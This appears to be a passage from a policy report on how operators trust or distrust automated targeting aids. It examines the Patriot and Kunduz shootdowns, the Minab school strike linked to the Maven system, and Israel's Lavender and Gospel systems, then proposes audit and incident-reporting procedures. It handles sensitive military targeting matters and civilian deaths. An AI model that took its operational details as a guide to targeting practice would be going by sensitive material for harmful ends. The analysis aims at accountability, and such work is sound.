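On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system itself had misclassified the aircraft. The operators had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

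Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists the eight contributory factors that the British board of inquiry identified. Five concern the Patriot side:

- the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile
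- the rules for engaging such a missile
- firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's autonomous operation, which here means working apart from its headquarters
- its procedures for querying transponders

The other three are the Tornado's transponder, its routing through controlled airspace, and orders and instructions. FlightGlobal adds that the transponder had probably lost power but seemed to the crew to be working. The two airmen may therefore also have trusted a faulty machine.

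Training is only part of one item on this list. If the battery's crew followed the rules, a better-trained crew following the same rules might also have fired. Better training could have helped the battery's crew question the classification, but they also needed something to check it against within a minute. The board's findings on classification criteria and communications matter because they concern what a crew has to work with.

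US Central Command held its own inquiry. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. They found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures, which left little basis for disciplining the operators.

On 2 April, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board described the friendly-fire incidents as chains of human and machine failures. It also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster,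 and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default.

Such a default makes sense against a salvo of ballistic missiles, when a few seconds' hesitation can be fatal, but less so when most of the objects in the sky are friendly aircraft. The Board proposed giving operators more control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

Kahn and colleagues cite a similar complaint from critics of the Army's air-defence training, that it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it, and they learnt to react quickly and engage early. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot training after the shootdowns, made much the same criticism of the training. Because a drill teaches operators to confirm an engagement quickly, a crew that becomes very good at it can also become worse at noticing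 when to stop.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 of the charity's staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). American special forces had spent five days supporting Afghan troops in a battle for the city. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports the military's finding that the ground commander and the aircrew both believed the gunship was firing on an insurgent-held site about 400 metres from the hospital.

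Major General William Hickman led the inquiry behind U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). According to the military's account, the crew's trust in their equipment went wrong in two stages. The gunship had moved away from its usual orbit because the crew feared a missile attack, and its sensors were less accurate from there. When the crew entered the intended target's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. The crew sensibly doubted this, searched nearby for a large building that matched the description they had received, and settled on the hospital.

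The gunship later returned to its original orbit, where the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the one that matched the description. Their doubt about the system had been reasonable when they were far away, but it lasted after they returned. This was closer to algorithm aversion than anything on Vincennes was. With calibrated trust, the crew would have gone back to the coordinates once the aircraft could use them accurately.

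Other checks also failed. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the no-strike list, which gives the locations of protected sites. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the hospital on their no-strike list but did not notice the match. The gunship's video link had also failed, so headquarters could not see what the crew saw. KPBS (2016) quotes the Pentagon's conclusion that the cause was "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures".

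The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. Commanders also ordered crews to load no-strike lists into their aircraft's databases before take-off. This gives crews a second source to check even if they are tired and convinced they have found the right building.

### Too much trust, too little, and both at once

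| Case | What the equipment indicated | What the crew acted on | Disciplinary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A steady climb, and a misleading Mode II code on a separate device | The code and spoken reports of a descent | One letter of censure, later withdrawn |
| Patriot and Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | The system's classification | No negligence found |
| Kunduz | First an open field, later the intended building | The building's appearance | Measures against 16 people |

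A course that taught only distrust might have helped the Patriot operators, if they had also had time and another source of information. On Vincennes, it might have made someone question the Mode II code, but the adviser needed to consult his machine more. At Kunduz, the crew already distrusted their system, and the course could have strengthened the habit that led them to the hospital. Similarly, in experiments on practice with failures, people who had met only one kind of error in training were still misled by another.

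It would be more useful to teach crews what to do when two sources disagree. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody settled the question. At Kunduz, the crew had coordinates for one building and a description that seemed to fit another. An instructor could train crews to stop at such a conflict and say aloud which reading they are rejecting and why.

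Stopping to check carries a risk, which differed from case to case. The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away, when he believed that any further delay put his ship in danger. The Patriot operators thought a missile was about to hit them. The gunship's crew could have held their fire and asked again with much less danger to themselves, so a rule to stop and check would have been easiest to follow at Kunduz.

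The penalties do not correspond to the number of deaths or the kind of mistake. The captain's adviser on Vincennes passed on a false report that he could have checked at a glance, and kept a clean record. At Kunduz, a tired crew with faulty equipment also failed to resolve a contradiction, and the military punished people well up the chain of command. The inquiries do not show whether either response made later crews more careful.

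### What the inquiries leave out

Investigators arrive after a disaster, so they seldom see the errors that users caught. If a Patriot operator doubted a false missile label and held fire, there was no crash for a board of inquiry to investigate. A researcher who counted only disasters could not tell whether crews catch the system's errors more often than they miss them.

Fogarty's report contains a rare partial count of ordinary encounters. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These figures suggest why a crew might come to expect any aircraft worth challenging to be military. They do not show how often someone mistook an airliner for a fighter and then corrected the mistake.

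Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the Iraq war, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to shootdowns. At one shootdown per million observations, two million observations would be expected to produce two. That rate would be excellent for most machines, but the outcome would still be terrible. Two shootdowns are also too few to show whether a later change in training worked, because a later war could have none by chance.

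Near misses would give investigators more evidence. On 8 June, 25 days before the Airbus was shot down, the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner. The American embassy apologised. The incident was the first documented conflict between an airliner and a ship of the task force, and it showed that a warship's instructions could endanger civilian aircraft even when no one fired.

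Hindsight is another problem. The captain of Vincennes counted the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. A reader who knows it was an Airbus can easily think of other reasons. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. Airliners also do not normally carry equipment to detect fire-control radar, which would explain why the aircraft did not react when the ship locked one on it. A trainer could use both explanations to teach crews which signs separate a fighter from an airliner and which do not, but it would be unfair to assume that the captain could have worked them out during a gun battle.

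Investigators can also be too lenient, especially with their own side. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and the ship he investigated was operating under that command. Crowe went further than Fogarty and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility. At Kunduz, too, the American military investigated itself. Doctors Without Borders received a two-hour briefing the day before the report came out but could not read it until its release.

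People who read the same evidence do not always agree on the cause. Crist thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal on Vincennes. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship. In the Tornado case, the British board pointed to Patriot's rules, criteria and training, while Central Command's announcement listed the aircraft's transponder first. A training officer who read only the announcement might conclude that the Patriot course needed no changes.

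Recorded data can settle some of these disputes. Crowe at first told reporters that the Airbus was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But analysts could not recover from his tapes what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own displays. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the British board's inquiry took 12 months, partly because the board struggled to get American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

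## AI decision aids in current wars

No government has yet investigated a strike planned with an AI decision aid and published findings as detailed as Fogarty's report on the Vincennes. The evidence from current wars consists mainly of official claims about speed, leaks to journalists and casualty counts by outside groups. Most of it concerns the American war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and Israel's war in Gaza.

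### Maven in operation

Project Maven began as an effort to find people and vehicles in drone video. The Pentagon sent its first algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. Google left the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. A five-year contract in 2024 allowed the Pentagon to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). By September 2026, the system had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Most of them probably never approve a target, but those who do need far more training than the rest.

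Maven now sits between the raw intelligence and the people who review targets. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, users plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and language models such as Claude summarise documents for them. The system can also suggest targets.

Accounts differ on how much the language model did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti writes that such models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Both could be true if the software ranked sites that were already on American lists. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), says that people make the final decision about what to attack and when, but his statement doesn't show how closely they looked at each target.

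The best-known claim for Maven's efficiency, from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET, is that about 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps roughly matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a war, and it measures how many targets were processed, not how many were correctly identified. The figure of 20 may also leave out people the cell still depends on, such as the analysts who maintain the target database.

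In round numbers, if 2,000 people each work a 12-hour day to handle 1,000 targets, each target gets 24 hours of human work. If 20 people do it, each target gets about 14 minutes. Software may do much of the remaining work well, but the 20 people need to know which parts it does not do.

Published accuracy figures are scarce and old. In February 2024, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with the software falling to 30% or lower in snow. At that time, an analyst who deferred completely to Maven's labels would have identified fewer tanks than one who ignored them, although the software could search far more video. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models, so the figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy today. They also measure only the software's ability to recognise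 objects in images.

Software can correctly detect a vehicle and still contribute to a wrongful attack, because someone has to work out who is inside. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, Shabibi writes, drawing on a book by Manson. The ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, he and two friends were on their way home from work. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

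*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total number of targets struck in Iran rose from more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours to 13,000 after a month. That is about 400 a day after the first day. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

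### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who declined to be named. Almost everyone else who has described how the school got onto the target list is also anonymous, so most of what follows about decisions inside the military rests on sources readers cannot identify.

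Counts of the dead differ. The Bloomberg investigation gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gives nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 in all. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children, or the reverse. In every count, most of the dead were children.

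The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site. By 2016 a fence divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the school had three public entrances and had been online for years. The changes to the site are the best-supported part of the account because anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check them.

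The American targeting database still listed the building as a Guard naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database, so the note never reached commanders, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the next few years, but no one corrected its entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July to ask why the school had stayed on the list.

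Old imagery may be only part of the problem. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the school was already walled off and painted. If that age is right, the images should have shown that the site had changed, but someone still had to compare them with the label.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN story in which three unnamed sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites. A Greek account of the same story, sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), adds that a senior officer had to approve each flagged site before it could join the strike list. If so, someone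 with authority decided on the school site or on a group of sites that included it.

Time was short because the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. The school was entered in the system under its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

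Two other checks might have caught the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war but that it is unclear whether the command used vetting. The command's civilian-harm staff, whose job includes mapping where civilians live and work, never reviewed the site. The officials attributed this to staff cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

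### What users expected Maven to do

Officials involved in the inquiry said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the data and that users' understanding of a tool often differs from its contract.

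The database entry was wrong, and those who believed Maven would catch the error misunderstood the tool's scope. Large target databases will always contain some wrong entries, and in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old. Such an entry is less likely to lead to a strike if users know they have to check its age themselves.

If the officials are right, these users made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were current. Most errors of omission happen when an alarm fails. But according to Palantir, Maven was not supposed to warn users about outdated data, so the absence of a warning was no evidence that the data were current.

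A course on Maven could correct this by listing what the software does not check. Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors among her students, but she was training them to stay alert for events that could come at any moment. Learning that Maven does not check a record's age is easier, because a unit can act on it once by adding a separate check to its planning.

The extra work might have been manageable. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a site's entry with a current image, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. Analysts can check fixed sites weeks before a war. The checks could take much longer if satellites had to take new pictures or if the same analysts were busy with mobile missile launchers.

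Centcom has not published what it taught its Maven users, so a gap in their training is only one possible explanation. Staff may have picked up the belief from colleagues or a demonstration. They may also have known that the target-development platform had alerts and assumed that Maven would pass them on. In that case, showing the date of each record in Maven would help more than additional training.

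CNN's account and Bloomberg's are hard to combine without knowing which platform the alerts appeared on, and Aydogan doesn't name it. If it was separate from Maven, senior officers could have dismissed a warning there, and people who later saw the target in Maven might not have known about it. If it was Maven, the software did flag old data, and the staff's expectation was largely correct. Training on scope would then have been less relevant, since the officers who set the warnings aside knew the intelligence was old. Two of CNN's sources said the officers did so for "expediency".

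Setting a warning aside for speed also differs from algorithm aversion. Nobody has reported that the officers thought the alerts were unreliable. They may have judged a delay more dangerous than a few bad entries, or seen so many alerts that checking them all looked impossible. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. A warning that appears on most entries in a list does little to help an officer choose which sites to check first.

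### The argument that people were to blame

In March, before these details came out, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Centcom had built its list of fixed targets over decades, and people had failed to notice or record that the building was now a school. An internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the mistake. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than the people who compiled the list.

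Later reporting supports much of this. People kept the wrong entry in the database, and The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published so far establishes that AI independently chose to attack a school. But how people use a tool can also lead them to make mistakes. Human reviewers are supposed to check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they had less reason to look for inconsistencies if they believed Maven had already done so. The officials involved in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

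Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Albergotti that future training would have to address the balance between people and machines. He also warned that users could rely too much on a machine's output and cut short their own review. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly found something similar at Centcom.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, according to one unnamed person. That person said the functions had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. By November, the company was stressing civilian protection in its dealings with Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new functions suggest that automated checking was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

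They also change what users need to learn. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data may now be partly right, which could make them less careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries are out of date and analysts working alone would find 30 of them, leaving 20. If the analysts stop looking and rely on the software, the unit is better off if the software finds 40, leaving 10, but worse off if it finds only 25, leaving 25. Training would therefore have to tell users what share of outdated entries the software finds, and Palantir or the Pentagon would have to measure it.

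### A report that has not come out

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation, which would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it, and the general submitted a report in April.

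Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that Centcom then "locked down" the interviews and allowed only a handful of officers to see them. After-action reviews are supposed to pass on this kind of information. American forces were still striking Iran, and the sources thought the interviews could have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes.

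The sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the standard post-strike assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official disputed their account, telling Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at once. The official attributed the delay after April to the need to look further into failures that went back years. Either way, commanders do not have the findings in the meantime.

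In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report on the school strike until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As of 4 December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released it. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. Officials familiar with the investigation describe it as almost complete, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls it ongoing.

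President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened, and UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The published report could settle which system showed the alerts, who saw them, and what Centcom's users had learnt about Maven, all of which matter for training.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza that have drawn similar criticism. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender assesses whether people are likely to be militants. Yuval Abraham described both in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, in November 2023 and April 2024. His articles relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence personnel.

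The army itself has promoted the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI-assisted system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Like the comparison between Maven's 20 users and the 2,000 in Iraq, his figures measure output but not how many targets were correct.

According to the six intelligence officers Abraham interviewed for the second article, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The total depended on where the army set the threshold, since a lower one adds more militants but also more people who merely resemble them. Abraham reported that the system sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants,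 and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone.

Abraham wrote that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were right. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone. It could fall outside that range if the threshold later changed, or if staff checked the names against the same intelligence that had produced the scores.

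The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name, so it could hardly reduce the errors Abraham listed. One person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

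The army rejected this account in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The account in *JUSTICE* agrees with this.

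The two accounts may differ partly because the army described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The rules might also require more checks for a senior commander than for a junior fighter, as Abraham's sources said they did. But if the officers' account is accurate, the reviews of junior fighters fell far short of an independent examination. The officers are unnamed and may have seen only part of the process, while the army has an interest in defending it. Records of how long each analyst had a file open and what else they consulted could resolve much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

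Better training might have helped in the Minab case, because some Centcom staff reportedly misunderstood what Maven checked. It could have done less about Lavender, because the officers Abraham interviewed said they already knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. They approved its names anyway because their superiors had authorised it and wanted more targets. More instruction about the error rate would not have given them more time or permission to slow down.

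### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual disasters cannot show whether decision aids increase civilian harm overall. Shabibi tries to answer that question with casualty records from Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for a decade before Maven arrived at their Baledogle base in December 2017. The headline conclusion is that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced. Shabibi also concludes, more cautiously, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm.

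The records showing which strikes used Maven are classified, so outside researchers can compare the periods before and after the software arrived, but not strikes with and without it. The American campaign in Somalia also changed a great deal in other ways at about the same time, and those changes could also explain a rise in harm.

The increase in strikes alone could account for a large rise in civilian harm. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four-year term, so the annual average rose from 6 to about 55. If the risk to civilians per strike had stayed the same, yearly harm would have risen about ninefold without any effect from Maven. For total harm to stay level, the risk per strike would have needed to fall by about 89%.

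Harm per strike is a fairer measure, but it could have changed for reasons other than Maven. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, including the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Commanders may also have attacked different kinds of target, such as groups of fighters instead of single leaders. If Maven made each strike safer while the new rules made it more dangerous, a comparison of the two periods would show only the combined effect.

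Changes in civilian harm are also hard to measure from the casualty records. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. A change in who looks for casualties, or in how hard they look, can make harm appear to rise when only the reporting has improved. Airwars estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, and uncertainty that large could hide a moderate change in either direction.

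Official figures would not help much, because the acknowledged deaths can be too few to measure a trend. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's documents listed seven reports of civilian casualties from the first half of 2019, with at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded.

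The before-and-after comparison therefore does not support the claim that Maven caused more civilian deaths. It also weakens any confident claim that Maven made strikes safer in those years, since such a claim should be backed by better results. The Pentagon could test both claims with its own records. It would need to identify the strikes in which Maven helped to find or track the target, and match them with strikes made without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Reviewers who do not know which strikes used Maven would then assess the harm. This would still be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because commanders may have used Maven in the harder cases.

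## How a review finding becomes a change to the system

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab school was no longer part of the naval base, but no procedure sent the analyst's note to someone who had to correct the target database. Reviews of decision aids can fail in the same way, and findings can be lost at more points when a company owns the software.

### From a noticed error to a changed tool

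CSET recommends modelling AI incident reporting on the armed services' existing mishap programmes. Such a programme would have to do much more than collect reports to get a tool repaired. The invented case of the water tanker that a model labelled as a missile launcher at sunset can illustrate the steps from report to repair.

The system should first save the evidence automatically, because people will save by hand only the cases they already suspect. The evidence consists of the image, the target's database entry, the model version and its settings, a copy of the user's screen, and a timed log of what the user opened and clicked. The database entry is easy to forget, but if an analyst corrects it the next morning, nobody can later see what the planners saw without a saved copy. The records also have to be kept long enough for errors to be discovered. If the system deletes its logs after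 30 days and a family's complaint arrives after 90, reviewers have little to work with.

Reviewers then classify the cause by what would have to change: the data, model, interface, procedure or training. One error often has several causes. In the tanker case, the model, the display and the length of the queue all contributed. Reviewers should use the label "user error" only after checking whether other users would have made the same mistake, because the label is tempting when it means nobody has to change the software.

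The report should go to an office that hears from every unit using the tool. One mislabelled tanker looks like bad luck, but the office can see a pattern when five units each report one, all at sunset and on the same software version. Other units still using the faulty version need a warning at once, and perhaps an order to switch off vehicle labels in low light until the developers have repaired the model.

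The person the review names as responsible for each repair also needs the authority and money to make it. Someone wrote the Minab note, but apparently no one was responsible for acting on it.

Retraining can also make a model worse, so developers should add images of the tanker, and of launchers filmed in the same light, to a permanent set of tests for every later version. They have to keep these images out of the training data, since a model can do well on images it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

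Users need further training after the model is repaired, because an analyst who learnt to distrust every label at sunset may keep rejecting correct ones.

Finally, someone has to check whether the fault comes back. In the invented case, the model mislabelled 35% of tankers at sunset. If the new version labels the next ten correctly, that is good evidence of improvement, because the old version would have done so only about 1% of the time (0.65 to the tenth power). If the fault had affected only 1% of cases, ten correct labels would be almost no evidence of improvement, because the old version would have produced them 90% of the time.

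### When a contractor owns the software

Neither the armed force nor the company can complete this route alone. The contract determines who does what, but a typical division might look like this:

| Step | Held by the armed force | Held by the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Images, target records, users' actions | Model versions, settings, internal logs |
| Classify the cause | What was really at the target, workload, procedures | The ability to rerun and alter the model |
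| Report it | Reports from its own units | Reports from other customers |
| Assign an owner | Authority over data, procedures and money | Engineers who can change the code |
| Make the fix | Database entries, rules, staffing | Model and display |
| Add the case to the tests | The pass mark and a set of undisclosed test cases | Tests before each release |
| Retrain users | Courses and qualifications | Notes on what has changed |
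| Check for recurrence | Audits in the field | Usage data, if the customer shares it |

An error can involve both the government and the company. If Palantir is right that it is not responsible for the data in Maven, correcting the school's database entry was the government's job. But whether Maven should have shown planners the age of the entry is a question about the display, which Palantir builds. Each has a reason to blame the other, so it would be better for an independent test organisation to classify serious errors.

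An armed force that wants to carry a review finding through to a change in the system needs a contract that gives it access to the logs, requires old model versions to be preserved, sets a deadline for repairing dangerous faults, and lets it test an update before it goes live. If the fault is in a language model that the contractor has licensed from another company, the contractor may be unable to repair it and may have to work around it.

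Secrecy is another obstacle, because an engineer without a security clearance can't look at the image the model got wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has people with high-level clearances, including former senior officers, inside Centcom's headquarters who keep the software running. Their presence should make faults quicker to diagnose, but it also means that some of the people best placed to explain a failure work for the company that makes the software.

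### Why reports from the field mislead

Military Times reported that, at the congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The question also matters to developers, because they see only a small, unrepresentative share of the errors.

In the earlier worked example, the reviewer stopped 30 of the tool's 50 wrong recommendations, let 20 through and rejected 95 good ones. Suppose the unit attacks all 875 approved targets, assessors can establish what was really there in 40% of cases, and the unit reports half the errors it learns of. It would learn of eight of the 20 errors and report four. The reported error rate would be about 0.5%, although 2.3% of the approved recommendations were wrong and the tool was wrong 5% of the time.

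Training the next version on these records would make matters worse. If developers treat every strike without a reported error as correctly labeled, 16 wrong labels enter the training data as correct. If they count every rejection as a mistake by the tool, they misjudge 95 of the 125 rejections, or 76%. The new model would reproduce the reviewers' habits, including the bad ones, and might seem more accurate because the reviewers would agree with it more often.

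Launchers that the software never marked do not appear in these records at all. A unit may learn of one only when it fires.

### Random audits

Auditors can avoid these distortions by choosing cases at random, before anyone knows how they turned out. They would include both approved and rejected recommendations, and use evidence the original reviewer did not rely on to determine whether each one was right.

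An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n recommendations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that confidence level, finding no errors in 60 recommendations rules out error rates above about 5%, and finding none in 300 rules out rates above about 1%.

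If the auditors do find errors, the limit is higher:

| Recommendations audited | Limit if no errors found | If one found | If two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence, so the true rate may be much lower. They are valid only if the auditors recognise every error they meet. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, 60 clean audits rule out only rates above about 6%.

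When the auditors can't tell what was there, they should report the case separately and not count it as correct. If they can't settle 60 cases out of 300 and find no errors in the other 240, the share of wrong recommendations in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Unsettled cases are probably not typical, either. A burnt-out vehicle that the auditors can't identify may also have been hard to identify before the strike.

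A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in particular conditions. Suppose that 285 of 300 clean audits come from open desert and 15 from snow-covered towns. The upper limit on the error rate is 1% overall but about 18% for the towns alone. A commander about to use the tool in the towns needs a larger sample from there. The audit count must start again after any update that changes the model's errors.

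At two hours each, 300 audits would take one person 15 working weeks. That is a lot for a small unit, but not for a command that strikes hundreds of targets a day. To look for omissions, auditors would also have to search randomly chosen stretches of video with the labels off.

### Reports that nobody answers

Most evidence on whether armed forces act on review findings comes from outside AI. Messer (2022), in *Improving AMC After Action Reports*, studied Air Mobility Command (AMC), which runs the US Air Force's transport and refuelling aircraft. He gave a questionnaire to eight officers and civilian officials who knew the command's after-action reports, and interviewed each for about half an hour.

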